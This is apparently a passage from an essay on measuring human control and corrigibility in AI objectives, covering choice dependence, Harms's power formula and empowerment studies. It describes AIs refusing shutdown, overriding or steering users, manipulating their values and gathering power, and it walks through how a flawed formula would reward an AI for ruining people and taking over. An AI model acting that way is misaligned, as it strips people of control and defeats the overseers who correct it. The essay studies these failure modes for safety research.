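Republican political philosophers (unrelated to the party) reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In *Capability and Freedom*, Pettit (2001) holds that someone is free in a choice between A and B only if her preference is decisive in two respects.

To be free in choosing between A and B, a person must get A if she prefers A and B if she prefers B. Otherwise, a prisoner could become free just by coming to prefer prison. The person's preference must also decide the outcome without depending on anyone's favour. Someone with a kind master may get whatever she prefers, but only while he remains kind. Pettit argues that if this counted as freedom, someone whose masters constantly interfered in her life could become free by learning to flatter them.

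STANDING OVERRIDE fails the first requirement, because Mara would not have stayed at home even if she had preferred to. Even ORDER may fail the second, although her choice dependence there is 1. If the AI could reverse her decisions but isn't disposed to, it is still her master, though a kindly one.

| Case | Frankfurt: is she responsible for moving? | Choice dependence | Pettit: is she free to move or stay? |
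|---|---|---|---|
| ORDER, AI unable to override her | Yes | 1 | Yes |
| ORDER, AI able to override her but not disposed to | Yes | 1 | No |
| STANDING OVERRIDE | Yes | 0 | No |

The two views are logically consistent, since Frankfurt is writing about responsibility for a past act and Pettit about freedom in a choice. Mara could be responsible for moving without having been free to stay. Pettit even allows that, in ordinary usage, someone who wants A may get it freely when B was blocked. But an authorship term in an AI's objective has a single value, which either falls when the AI installs an override or doesn't. If it doesn't, the AI can put overrides behind all of Mara's decisions without lowering that value. That is a strong reason to side with Pettit when writing an objective, even for someone who sides with Frankfurt when giving credit for past outcomes.

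It is harder to say how far to follow Pettit. In *Athletic Policy, Passive Well-Being*, Begon (2015) discusses a disabled woman who can go out whenever she likes, either because kind volunteers always help her or because she has servants who must obey. The economist Amartya Sen treats the two arrangements as giving her the same capability. Begon disagrees, since the volunteers' goodwill may run out and she may have to work to keep it. In a footnote, Begon suggests replacing the servants with machines. An AI assistant could be like the servants if Mara can count on its obedience, or like the volunteers if the developer can change its policy next month.

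Suppose there is a 5% chance that a software update will turn ORDER into STANDING OVERRIDE. Mara's choice dependence is 0.95 if we average over the policies the AI might have, and 0 if we take the worst policy it could have. The worst-case value will be 0 for almost any useful assistant, because software that can book a van can also cancel one, so we can't use that value to distinguish a trustworthy assistant from a domineering one.

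List and Valentini (2016), in *Freedom as independence*, also require the robust absence of constraints, but on their non-moralized conception, a constraint can count whether or not anyone was entitled to impose it. This would suit a formula, since the AI would not have to judge which of its powers were legitimate. But Moen (2023), in *Freedom and its unavoidable trade-off*, argues that freedom as independence is impossible to achieve, and that the republican demand for protection is too vague to give a definite verdict. Pettit allows that independence of favour comes in degrees, depending on how difficult it is for others to impose their will. A usable formula would need a similar scale, perhaps based on how many people would have to agree before the AI could start overriding her.

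### Getting one's way and having a say

Sen's account of freedom includes cases in which a person makes no choice. In an example that Pettit discusses, doctors withhold a treatment that an unconscious patient is known not to want, although they think this lowers the chance of recovery. Sen holds that this serves the patient's liberty. The patient has effective power, because things go as he or she would choose, but lacks procedural control, which would require making the choice.

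Mara has both effective power and procedural control in ORDER. In MIND READING, she has complete effective power, because M = W, but no procedural control. Whether she has lost anything depends on how much procedural control matters. Begon quotes the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who says that it sometimes matters little whether a person brought about a result herself. Someone who lives where there is no malaria benefits without having controlled the mosquitoes. Begon accepts this about well-being but argues that governments should still promote control, out of respect for people as agents who set their own goals. For similar reasons, it seems more important for Mara to choose her town than to control its mosquitoes.

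Sen doesn't reduce everything to effective power either. Sen (2020) argues in *Human Rights and Capabilities* that some human rights concern the fairness of a process and can't be adequately captured by analyzing what people are able to do or be. *Concepts and Measures of Agency* includes both effective power and direct control in Sen's idea of agency, and notes that measures used in development research tend to focus on control. Measures of control would give MIND READING a low score, while a measure of effective power would give it the maximum.

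Pettit sets conditions that MIND READING doesn't quite meet. Even if Mara's preference routinely comes true, it has to come true because it is her preference. If others act on a guess about it, she also has to be able to change the arrangement when they guess wrong, which Pettit calls virtual control. An AI that acts on her wants "whatever she says" doesn't give her that control, but one that acted on her wants and stopped whenever she objected would, even if she never had to object.

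Voting theorists draw a related distinction between success and decisiveness. A voter is successful if the result matches her vote, and decisive if changing her vote would have changed the result. Suppose Mara and two housemates settle questions by majority vote, and all eight combinations of yes and no are equally likely. She is successful in six of the eight, because she loses only when both housemates vote against her. She is decisive in the four where her housemates disagree with each other.

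Now suppose Mara's two housemates are a couple who always vote together, so her vote can no longer change the outcome. If she shares their tastes, she will always be successful but never decisive. An AI that maximized her success could similarly choose the outcomes itself and then persuade her to like them. Maximizing her decisiveness instead would prevent this, but decisiveness is choice dependence applied to votes, so it has the same problem with outcomes that would have happened anyway. If all three housemates vote to repaint the kitchen, none of them is decisive.

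### What counts as choosing differently

The phrase "had she chosen differently" can mean three things. Mara might have performed a different act, such as saying something else or not clicking. She might have reached a different decision about moving. Or she might have wanted something different. The table assumes that she normally decides according to her wants and reports her decisions truthfully, and that the plan in APPROVAL CLICK does not depend on what she wants.

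| Case | Different act | Different decision | Different wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORDER | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| APPROVAL CLICK | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| STANDING OVERRIDE | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MIND READING | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| WHIM | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the measure requires only that a different act would have changed the outcome, WHIM and APPROVAL CLICK score as high as ORDER. In WHIM, a different shoe would have kept Mara at home, but deciding or wishing to stay would not have made her put on a different shoe. The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argue that someone is responsible for an act if the process that produced it responds to reasons, even if she had no alternative. They call this guidance control. Mara has it over the move in STANDING OVERRIDE, where she weighed the reasons for moving, but not in WHIM, where her choice of shoe did not respond to reasons for or against moving.

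Requiring a different decision deals with WHIM and APPROVAL CLICK, but an AI that predicts well can still control outcomes without lowering the score much. Suppose the AI has a preference about each of a hundred of Mara's decisions and can tell that she will agree with it on eighty. It leaves those eighty to her, so each has a choice dependence of 1. It makes the other twenty itself, so each of those scores 0. Her average is 0.8, even though all hundred outcomes are the ones the AI wanted. Black uses the same strategy, since he prefers not to intervene unnecessarily. To detect the AI's control over the eighty, we have to ask what would have happened if Mara had wanted something else. In each case, the AI would have predicted her disagreement and made the decision itself.

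Asking whether the outcome would have changed if the person had wanted something else also reveals threats. If the AI threatens to withdraw something Mara can't do without unless she moves, the outcome still depends entirely on her decision, because she can refuse. But it doesn't depend on what she wants if she would have given in even while wanting to stay. Milder pressure is harder to classify. *Understanding Freedom as Independence (2016)* gives the example of an office manager who suggests that an employee who wants a promotion should wash the manager's car every weekend, and asks whether the employee then washes it freely.

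One could take the lowest of the three scores, which would give ORDER 1 and every other case in the table 0. (Harms's measure of human power, which compares actions that follow a person's values with actions that follow random ones, uses only differences in values.) Taking the lowest score would mean siding against Frankfurt on STANDING OVERRIDE and against Sen's broad view of liberty on MIND READING, and both disputes are still open. It would also require knowing what Mara wants, which the AI might be able to learn only by watching her closely.

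It would also need a theory of which wants count. Suppose the Mara who resolved to stay near her sick father would stay however much she longed to leave. If her wants are her longings, her decision doesn't depend on them and she scores 0, although it may be the most considered decision of her life. Martin Luther is supposed to have said, when he refused to recant, that he could "do no other", and people usually admire him more for it. So wants must include commitments. But then "had she wanted something different" describes a woman who doesn't care about her father in the same way, and an AI has little evidence about what that woman would do.

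### Who sets the menu

SHORTLIST shows how much the formula can miss when it takes the options as given. Mara sees two towns and will live in whichever she picks, so her choice dependence is 1. Suppose the AI knows how she ranks all sixty-four towns and wants her to live in a particular one. It can show her that town alongside the one she ranks last. This works for every town but her last choice, so the AI can almost entirely decide where she lives even though her choice dependence is at its maximum.

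Standard economics treats such losses as harmless if the person still gets her best option. Sen (1987), in *Freedom of Choice*, objects that choosing an option x from a large set (x/S) differs from choosing it from a small one (x/T). Someone who is fasting goes without food she could eat, so if the food disappears, she is starving instead. Removing an option she had already rejected has changed what she is doing, and it can also change what she prefers. Sen says that he might read *The Times* when other newspapers are available, but choose something else if the government insisted on *The Times*.

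A formula could let the menu vary by calculating how often Mara would get her favourite town if each of the sixty-four were equally likely to be her favourite. If the AI shows the same pair whatever she wants, she gets it 2 times in 64, or about 3%. If it builds the list from her stated wishes and always includes her favourite, she gets it 100% of the time. This separates a helpful shortlist from one that steers her, which the number of towns on the list can't do. The size of the menu is also a poor guide because, as Pettit notes, the value of being free to choose between two things depends on how one values them. Sixty-two more towns that Mara would hate would add very little to the value of her choice.

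Testing whether the outcome would have changed if the person had been offered different options requires deciding which missing options to attribute to the AI. Begon argues that people should have some control over which opportunities are available to them, as well as over which ones they take up. Critics of that view think it absurd to demand control over whether there is malaria. Mara can't reasonably complain that there are only sixty-four towns, since that is a matter of geography, but she can complain if the AI hid sixty-two of them. Many cases fall in between. For example, the AI may have left out a town because the rents were too high, or because it never looked at that town.

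The options offered also determine which parts of the outcome a person can choose. Mara's list has two new towns but no option to stay where she is, so her pick has a choice dependence of 1 for where she moves and 0 for whether she moves. An AI could steer her into leaving by asking only which town she prefers, and if its developers scored only that question, they would still record a choice dependence of 1.

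## A measure of human power and how it fails

Choice dependence gives different answers depending on whether one imagines Mara acting, deciding or wanting differently. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, combined wants and actions in one formula and wrote it for an AI to maximise. It comes from a series of essays, introduced in *0. CAST* (Harms, 2024), about corrigibility, an AI's disposition to help people correct it and its mistakes. The formula measures a person's power, meaning how much better the world turns out, judged by her values, when her actions follow those values than when they follow randomly drawn ones.

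### The causal graph and local power

The formula uses a causal graph with four variables. The environment x is everything that comes before the person's values, including her genes, any brainwashing, and the AI's policy. Her values v assign a number to every outcome. Her action a is what she deliberately says or does. The domain d is the part of the world in question, such as her diet. The environment affects the other three variables, her values affect her action and the domain, and her action affects the domain.

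The arrow straight from values to domain is there because people reveal what they want without meaning to. Harms at first compared a person's action with doing nothing, but this arrow made that comparison misleading. Suppose an AI reads Mara's wishes from her body language and, as soon as she does anything at all, arranges the world to suit them. She is much better off than if she had done nothing, even though it makes no difference which action she takes.

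The final formula therefore changes only where the action comes from:

1. Take her values v, and draw a second set of values v′ from a fixed distribution Q.
2. Draw an action that a person with values v would take. Work out what happens if the world sees that action but otherwise responds to a person with values v′. Rate the result by v.
3. Draw an action that a person with values v′ would take, and work out what happens to that person. Rate this result by v too.
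4. Subtract the average rating in step 3 from the average rating in step 2.

In symbols,

local power(x, v) = E[v(d)] − E[v(d′)],

where d comes from P(D | x, v′, a) with a drawn from P(A | x, v), and d′ comes from P(D | x, v′, a′) with a′ drawn from P(A | x, v′). E is the average over all of these draws. Because the world responds to v′ in both terms, any benefit that reaches her without passing through her action cancels out.

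The environment also stays fixed. Otherwise an AI could flip a coin, use the result to decide both what Mara will want and what it will do, and get credit for the match.

### Queen Alice's dinner

Harms's example is a queen, Alice, whose servants bring her one of three foods. On a scale from −100 to 100, she values pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50. She orders her favourite 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. Her clumsy servants bring what she ordered 70% of the time and each of the other two foods 15% of the time.

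Pizza therefore arrives with probability 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.645, and the other two with probability 0.1775 each. By Alice's values, the average dinner is worth

0.645 × 80 + 0.1775 × 10 + 0.1775 × (−50) = 44.5.

For the second term, Q gives each food a random whole number from −100 to 100. A queen with random tastes is equally likely to order any of the three foods, so the average dinner is worth (80 + 10 − 50)/3 = 13.3 to Alice. Alice's local power is the difference between the two terms, about 31.

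| Servants | First term | Second term | Local power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy | 44.5 | 13.3 | 31.2 |
| Perfectly obedient | 70 | 13.3 | 56.7 |
| Read her face and ignore her orders | 13.3 | 13.3 | 0 |
| Obedient, but force her to order pizza | 80 | 80 | 0 |

In the last two rows Alice gets pizza at every meal and has no power. The face-readers respond to v′ in both terms, so her order makes no difference. The forced order came up when a commenter asked Harms why an AI wouldn't make people ask for whatever is easiest to provide. If every queen has to say "pizza", her action no longer depends on her values, and the two terms are again equal.

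These figures are for one queen in one environment. Power in general is local power averaged over values v that also come from Q. With the same ordering habits, that average is about 23 for clumsy servants and about 43 for perfect ones.

### Mara's power

To apply the formula to Mara, suppose that under Q she is equally likely to want to move or to stay, and that getting her wish is worth 1 and not getting it is worth 0. In SHORTLIST, suppose that each of the sixty-four towns is equally likely to be her favourite, that her favourite is worth 1 and the rest 0, and that the AI shows her the same pair of towns whatever she wants.

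| Case | Her action follows her values | Her action follows random values | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORDER | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| APPROVAL CLICK | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| STANDING OVERRIDE | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| MIND READING | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| WHIM | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| SHORTLIST | 2/64 | 1/64 | 1/64 |

In the yes-or-no cases, the highest possible score is 1/2. If Mara decides as she wishes, her power in these cases is half her choice dependence. The AI that moves her 95% of the time when she says move and 35% of the time when she says stay gives her a choice dependence of 0.60, and so a power of 0.30.

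This measure gives the best results so far. ORDER gets the top score, WHIM and APPROVAL CLICK get zero, and SHORTLIST gets close to zero without a separate count of options. If the AI built the shortlist from what Mara told it and always included her favourite, she would score 63/64. The zeros for STANDING OVERRIDE and MIND READING conflict with Frankfurt and with Sen's broader notion of liberty, as before, but they are reasonable for a measure of how much Mara can bring about from now on.

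### Why the values come from a fixed distribution

The measure draws Mara's values from Q, even when the AI has good evidence about what she really wants. Harms considered using the AI's actual beliefs instead, and found that this gives the AI a reason to tamper with her.

Suppose the AI is 95% sure that Mara wants to move. If Q matched that belief, her power in ORDER would be 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095, because a randomly drawn Mara would nearly always want the same thing as the real one. The AI could raise her power to 0.5 by making her wishes as unpredictable as a coin toss. If a person's local power were negative, the AI would gain by making that person's wishes completely predictable instead. If Q is fixed in advance, neither change affects the score.

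A fixed Q also gives the AI a reason to wait for Mara even when it knows what she will say, which the off-switch game didn't do. Harms imagines a person who almost certainly wants her AI to shut down. The AI knows this but waits for the order, because once it has shut down it can't respond to any other order she might have given.

The drawback is that somebody has to choose Q. There are infinitely many possible value functions, so they can't all get equal weight. Harms gives simpler ones more weight but admits that this is somewhat arbitrary. The value functions also have to share the same bounded scale, or the ones with the largest numbers would dominate the average. Real people's values are rarely simple, so most of the score comes from satisfying value functions that no real person has.

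The problem gets worse when the formula covers more than one decision. Harms tried averaging over many moments, with new values drawn from Q at each. An AI told to shut down might then refuse, because shutting down would leave Mara without a capable servant in later years. Telling the AI that she will never want one again doesn't help, since Q doesn't change with evidence. Harms preferred to give the present moment most of the weight, but left the details open.

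### Penalising changes to her values

Fixing Q removes the reward for changing people's values without giving the AI any reason to leave them alone. If a treatment that taught Mara to give clearer orders also changed what she cared about, the AI would go ahead with it. Harms therefore proposed this objective:

corrigibility = gain in power × similarity of values.

The gain in power is relative to an AI that does nothing, which is one of several possible reference policies. Harms calls this gain "empowerment", but it differs from the information-theoretic quantity of the same name. Similarity compares the values the person is likely to have under the AI's policy with those she would have had if it did nothing. It is 1 if the two distributions of values are identical and falls towards 0 as they become more different. Harms multiplied the gain by the similarity because there was no obvious way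 to weight them in a sum.

Harms suggests e^(−D) as one possible similarity function, where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. Suppose Mara would have been equally likely to want to move or to stay, and a long talk with the AI about both towns makes it 80% likely that she wants to move. D is then 0.19, similarity is 0.82, and the AI loses 18% of its score, whether it gave her accurate information or played on her fears.

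Harms recognized from the start that the penalty would discourage even a conversation about the history of philosophy, and might lead an AI to brainwash people into forgetting what they had learned from it. A commenter added that the penalty would also stop the AI from protecting people. If a propagandist would have changed Mara's values had the AI done nothing, then shielding her makes her values differ from the reference, and the AI is penalized. Harms agreed, and added that the AI couldn't even give Mara the means to protect herself, and in the extreme might manipulate her to produce the change the propagandist would have caused.

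Harms suggests comparing the AI with one that freezes for a minute, instead of one that never acts. This would help with protection, because a minute's inaction hardly changes anybody's values. Harms doesn't claim that this comparison separates learning from manipulation, and says there has been dishearteningly little progress on that problem over the years.

### How the two terms cancel

The more serious fault is in the power formula itself. Harms found it by chance while working through a toy problem that somebody had asked about, and published it in November 2025, seventeen months after the formula appeared.

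To see the fault, assume that a person's actions reveal her values exactly, and that the AI is powerful enough to bring about any outcome. Let f(w, s) be the outcome it chooses for a person who wants w and whose actions express s. Power then simplifies to

average over v and v′ of [v(f(v′, v)) − v(f(v′, v′))].

In the first term, the person wants v′ but acts like someone who wants v. In the second, her actions match her wants, as they normally do.

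Harms had reasoned that an AI maximising this would be obedient. To make the first term large, it should carry out the request expressed by the action. Making the second term small would also help, but there the AI has only v′ to go on, so it can't aim for outcomes that score badly under v in particular. If it served v′ badly anyway, it would risk lowering the first term too.

But the AI can tell the two situations apart by comparing w with s. It obeys when they differ, and when they match it brings about the outcome that is bad under the widest range of possible values. If v and v′ are the same, the two terms cancel however terrible this outcome is, so the AI loses nothing. If v and v′ are different, the outcome appears only in the second term, which is subtracted, so the AI gains.

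Mara's decision is enough to check this. Let Q contain two equally likely sets of values, one for a Mara who wants to move and one for a Mara who wants to stay. Each Mara rates the outcome she wants at 10, the other at 0, and a third possibility, ruin, at −10. The obedient AI does what she says. The ruinous AI does what she says if she misstates what she wants, and ruins her if she states it truthfully.

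| Wish that rates the outcome (v) | Second draw (v′) | Obedient AI | Ruinous AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move | Move | 10 − 10 = 0 | −10 − (−10) = 0 |
| Move | Stay | 10 − 0 = 10 | 10 − (−10) = 20 |
| Stay | Move | 10 − 0 = 10 | 10 − (−10) = 20 |
| Stay | Stay | 10 − 10 = 0 | −10 − (−10) = 0 |
| Average (power) | | 5 | 10 |

The AI that ruins Mara scores twice as high. The real Mara says what she means, so the AI ruins her every time. Its score comes from obedience that happens only in situations that never arise.

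The failure requires an outcome that both versions of Mara would hate. If moving and staying were the only possibilities, the worst outcome for one version would be the best for the other, and the obedient AI would get the highest available score. That may be part of why toy examples didn't expose the problem sooner. The real world has many outcomes that almost everyone would hate, and Harms concludes that an AI maximising the formula would make itself impossible to correct, take over, and then wreck as much of the universe as it could. The penalty for changing values wouldn't prevent this, since the AI can ruin Mara without changing what she wants.

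Hiding Mara's wants from the AI, so that it sees only her words, would prevent the particular trick above, but the minus sign would still cause problems. Suppose the AI carries out every order in a way that anyone with the opposite wish would detest. If Mara says move, it demolishes her old home after she leaves. If she says stay, it gets her banned from the new town for life. She rates the result at 9 instead of 10, because she would have liked to keep the option, while a Mara with the opposite wish rates it at −10. The difference in the two middle rows is now 9 − (−10) = 19, and power is 9.5, nearly double the score for plain obedience. Harms noticed this kind of incentive in 2024 and called it somewhat worrying, but didn't yet see where it could lead.

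### Patching the formula

Harms considered two patches. The simpler one deletes the second term and maximises the average of v(d) alone. The other keeps a second term, but in it the world responds to a third set of values, v*. The person in that term is then no more likely to act on her own wants than the person in the first term, so the AI learns nothing useful by comparing wants with words. In a review posted under *0. CAST*, a reader suggests halving the second term instead and asks for somebody to test this.

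All three can be tried on Mara's two wishes. The spiteful AI in the table is the one that demolishes her old home.

| Formula | Obedient AI | Ruinous AI | Spiteful AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 10 | 9.5 |
| Second term deleted | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Third set of values | 5 | 2.5 | 9.5 |
| Second term halved | 7.5 | 5 | 9.25 |

Every fix makes obedience score higher than ruin, but only deleting the second term also makes it score higher than spite. Drawing a third set of values leaves the spiteful AI's score exactly as it was. Harms also criticizes this version for being even more complicated, keeping the minus sign, and not cleanly capturing what power means.

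Deleting the term causes a different problem when the person's action doesn't make her wishes clear. Suppose Mara gives an answer that fits either wish. Moving her and leaving her where she is would each be worth 5 on average. If the AI could instead acquire enough money and influence to do either one later, Mara might rate that at 8 whichever wish she has. The AI would still have a reason to get her to explain herself, because an obeyed order is worth 10, but until she does, it also has a reason to gather power without being asked. Harms finds this worrying, and says it could happen if having the AI gather power would serve most possible values.

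Deleting the second term also means the formula no longer measures power. An AI that ignored Mara and gave her something she would rate at 9 whatever she wanted would score 9 out of 10. The second term was meant to reduce that score to zero. Without it, the formula rewards outcomes that most people would like, and Mara's choice matters only to the extent that people's wishes conflict. But keeping the term rewards the AI for making things worse for people whose wishes she doesn't share.

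Harms has discarded the formula, keeping it only as a cautionary tale, and now advises extreme caution about putting a minus sign in front of any term that stands for what a person values. A note added to *0. CAST* says that the formalism "failed catastrophically". The original essays had already warned that it was certainly wrong in some way, needed too much computation to use at scale, and was unfit to be the centre of an AI's training. Harms thought it would be safer to train an AI on carefully chosen examples of corrigible behaviour, because people are better at spotting a bad action in a concrete case than a bad equation.

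The idea entered a research plan despite that warning. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) lists five ways to train a corrigible language model. One is reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from numerical rewards. The reward would be a formal measure of corrigibility, for which the paper cites Harms's earlier work. The paper came out about five months before Harms announced the flaw. By Harms's account, none of the other researchers who had read the formula had noticed it either, though not many had checked the mathematics. Training on that reward, by contrast, would have pushed an AI toward the highest-scoring policy from the start.

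Harms still values formal work. *How I'm Evaluating Corrigibility Grant Applications* (Harms, 2026) describes mathematics as of limited use in building today's AI systems but extremely valuable for testing intuitions, and reports that almost none of the more than 100 applicants to a new research fund proposed any. *Corrigibility Research Fund Grantees Round 1* (Harms, 2026) lists a $20,000 grant to one pair who did, Xuanyi Wang and Shuo Li Liu. They plan to spend eight weeks building a definition from things researchers can observe, such as system prompts and transcripts of people correcting an AI, and to check their proofs by computer. Harms is unsure whether they will make progress.

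## Empowerment as a count of what a person can bring about

Empowerment measures, in bits, how much a person's actions can affect what happens later. It can be calculated without reference to the person's values, whereas Harms's formula requires someone to choose a distribution over the values that person might have.

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, proposed it as a general-purpose goal for animals and robots. They asked what a bacterium surrounded by sugar, a high-ranking chimpanzee and a person with money in the bank have in common, and answered that all three have more options. Counting the available actions would be a poor way to measure this, since several actions can have the same result. They instead treated the link from actions to results as a communication channel, like a telephone line. The agent sends a sequence of n actions, and its sensors receive whatever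 they register n steps later. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel:

empowerment = max I(actions; later state),

where I is mutual information and the maximum is over every way of acting, meaning every set of probabilities for the possible action sequences. It is zero if nothing the agent does makes a difference to what it perceives.

Klyubin and colleagues counted only effects that the agent can perceive, but later researchers often use the state of the world instead. This choice matters less than the use of capacity, which is the maximum mutual information between actions and effects across all ways of choosing actions. Capacity distinguishes causes from correlations, unlike mutual information by itself, because calculating capacity means imagining that the agent is free to pick any action, whatever its reasons.

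Effective empowerment is calculated from how the person actually acts, rather than by maximizing over all the ways they could act. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) adopted it in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, partly because an assistant can estimate it by watching what people do.

### A room with four doors

Suppose Mara is in a room with four doors that lead to four different places, and she has time to try one. If all four are unlocked, her action can have four results, so her empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If three are locked, trying any of those three leaves her in the room, so there are two possible results and her empowerment is 1 bit.

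Her effective empowerment depends on her habits. The figures in the table apply if she tries the doors as often after three are locked as she did before, and if the one left open is her favourite.

| | All unlocked | Three locked |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 2 | 1 |
| Effective, if she tries all four equally often | 2 | 0.81 |
| Effective, if she tries her favourite 70% of the time and the others 10% each | 1.36 | 0.88 |
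| Effective, if she always uses her favourite | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, Mara's actions carry no information because everyone knows which door she will use. Locking the other three doors therefore leaves this measure unchanged, although she can no longer change her mind about where to go. Empowerment, however, falls by a bit whatever her habits are.

### Assistants that don't guess goals

An assistant that tries to infer what a person wants can get it wrong. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) proposes increasing the person's empowerment instead, and illustrates the idea with a robot that operates four doors. One door is too small for the person, and two others lead to the same place, so the robot needs to open only two of the four. The assistant's reward is an ordinary task reward plus a constant times the person's empowerment.

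The first test used a grid where heavy blocks trapped a simulated person in the centre, and an assistant could move the blocks. An assistant that inferred goals always succeeded when one of its two candidate goals was right. When the real goal wasn't among its candidates, the person reached it only 55% of the time, because the assistant sometimes put a block on top of it. The empowerment assistant succeeded every time, but the person took 4.8 steps on average, compared with 2.6 in the best case for goal inference.

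In a second test, 20 people tried to land a simulated spacecraft with help from an AI copilot. Calculating empowerment was too slow for this, so Du and colleagues roughly approximated it by measuring how widely the craft's final positions varied when the computer tried random actions. People landed successfully 33% of the time when the copilot's reward included this term and 17% when it didn't. With too much weight on the term, however, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered, which kept the craft able to go anywhere but stopped the pilot from steering it.

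Myers and colleagues replaced the random trials with a learned estimate of effective empowerment, which let them use more complicated environments. In the cooking game Overcooked, their assistant helped a simulated cook earn an average reward of 91 in a cramped kitchen. The cook earned 69 with an assistant that acted at random and 5 with Du and colleagues' method.

They also proved a link between effective empowerment and what people want. Under certain assumptions, and over a long enough horizon, a person's average reward can't fall below a multiple of the square root of her effective empowerment, so raising her effective empowerment raises the guaranteed minimum for her average reward. One assumption is that the rewards people might have are spread evenly over all possible states of the world. Under this assumption, a certain pattern of dust on the floor is as likely to matter to Mara as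 the town she lives in.

### Teaching a language model when to stop

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to language models that suggest code while somebody is programming. They reasoned that a programmer has little empowerment while writing predictable code, so an assistant should write that code and stop where the programmer has a decision to make.

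They built the training data from finished programs:

1. Cut a program off at a random point.
2. Use a language model to estimate how likely each possible length of the real continuation was.
3. Keep the longest continuation whose total probability is above a threshold.
4. Train the assistant to suggest exactly that much and then stop.

Suppose the threshold is 80% and the next four pieces of code have probabilities of 95%, 95%, 93% and 50%. The combined probability is 84% for the first three and 42% for all four, so the assistant learns to stop after the third.

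This training raised the success rate on hard coding problems by an average of 192% over ordinary fine-tuning when another language model played the programmer. In a study with 18 people, 78% said they would rather use the empowerment assistant than an untrained model limited to short suggestions. Participants accepted 8.08% of the assistant's suggestions, compared with 6.18% of the other model's, and later deleted less of what they had accepted. The assistant made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person instead of 333, and its suggestions were about half as long.

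These results are good evidence for an assistant that stops at decision points, but weaker evidence for maximising empowerment, because the training uses the improbability of a programmer's next words instead of calculating how much she can affect. Ellis and colleagues describe this improbability as a rough estimate of an upper limit on her effective empowerment.

They also suggest that an assistant could automatically take actions that the person would predictably take. That is harmless when the action is typing a closing bracket, but if the assistant is 95% sure that Mara will decide to move, a threshold of 80% would let it book the van without asking her. As in the off-switch game, her protection shrinks as the AI gets better at predicting her.

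The same formula can measure an AI's power. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) estimates how much a language model's actions affect its environment and uses the result as a proxy for the model's capability.

### What happens to everybody else

An assistant that gives one person more options can take options from others. If Mara's assistant reserved a flat in each of ten towns so she could decide later, nine other people might have nowhere to live. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studies this effect on a five-by-five grid with a user, a bystander and an assistant that works only for the user. The user and the bystander walk towards goals that move once reached, and boxes and walls get in their way.

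They add up the bystander's effective empowerment over an episode, giving later steps slightly less weight. Disempowerment is

D = (bystander's total with a reference assistant) − (bystander's total with the trained assistant),

and the trained assistant disempowers the bystander if D is positive. The reference policy is an assistant that picks its actions at random. If the bystander's total is 12 bits with the random assistant and 9 with the trained one, D is 3.

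Their theorem concerns trade-off actions, which raise the user's present and future empowerment and lower the bystander's, compared with the reference. The bystander ends up disempowered if the trained assistant takes these actions more often than the random one would, and the bystander's losses from the extra trade-offs exceed any gains from everything else the assistant does differently. For example, ten extra trade-offs that each lower the bystander's empowerment by half a bit would outweigh gains of 3 bits. The result follows almost directly from adding up gains and losses, but it does attribute the disempowerment to how often the assistant chooses such actions as well as to the layout of the room.

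The experiments compared two assistants, one trained to maximise the user's empowerment and one trained to infer the user's goal and help with it. Each had four levels of ability, with 100 randomly generated layouts per level. The table shows the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

| What the assistant can do | Maximises user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
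| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

Rates ranged from 27% to 96% overall, but the empowerment assistant's highest was 56%. More ability didn't always increase harm. When the empowerment assistant gained the power to move any box, its rate fell from 56% to 31%, perhaps because it had more ways to help the user without getting in the bystander's way. The power to freeze the bystander made the goal-inferring assistant much more harmful, and Yang and colleagues suggest that it treated the bystander's movements as interference. The empowerment assistant had less reason to freeze anyone, because its calculations already modeled the bystander as moving at random.

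The assistants harmed the bystander in several ways. One assistant, which could push boxes but not pull them, pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. Another built a narrow gap out of boxes and stood in it. In one layout the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant left the box where it was.

The result in that last case depends heavily on the reference policy. A random assistant would sometimes move the box by accident, so leaving it there counts as disempowerment. If the reference were an assistant that did nothing, the bystander would be equally trapped in both conditions, and D would be zero.

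The estimates of empowerment are also simpler than the definition. They measure how much the first of three moves affects where a person ends up if everybody moves at random rather than following their actual plans.

Yang and colleagues also tried maximising the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested this on 110 further layouts in which people had to collect a key before entering their goal. The original empowerment assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The new objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. The sum weights both people equally, which was only a starting point because there is no agreed answer to whose options should count for more.

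### A thousand pointless buttons

In Mara's cases, her action is whatever she says, clicks, wears or picks, and the later state is where she ends up living. The table assumes that her possible wishes are all equally likely, that the shoes are all equally likely, and that she reports her wishes truthfully.

| Case | Empowerment | Effective empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| ORDER | 1 | 1 |
| APPROVAL CLICK | 1 | 0 |
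| STANDING OVERRIDE | 0 | 0 |
| MIND READING | 0 | 1 |
| WHIM | 1 | 1 |
| SHORTLIST | 1 | 1 |

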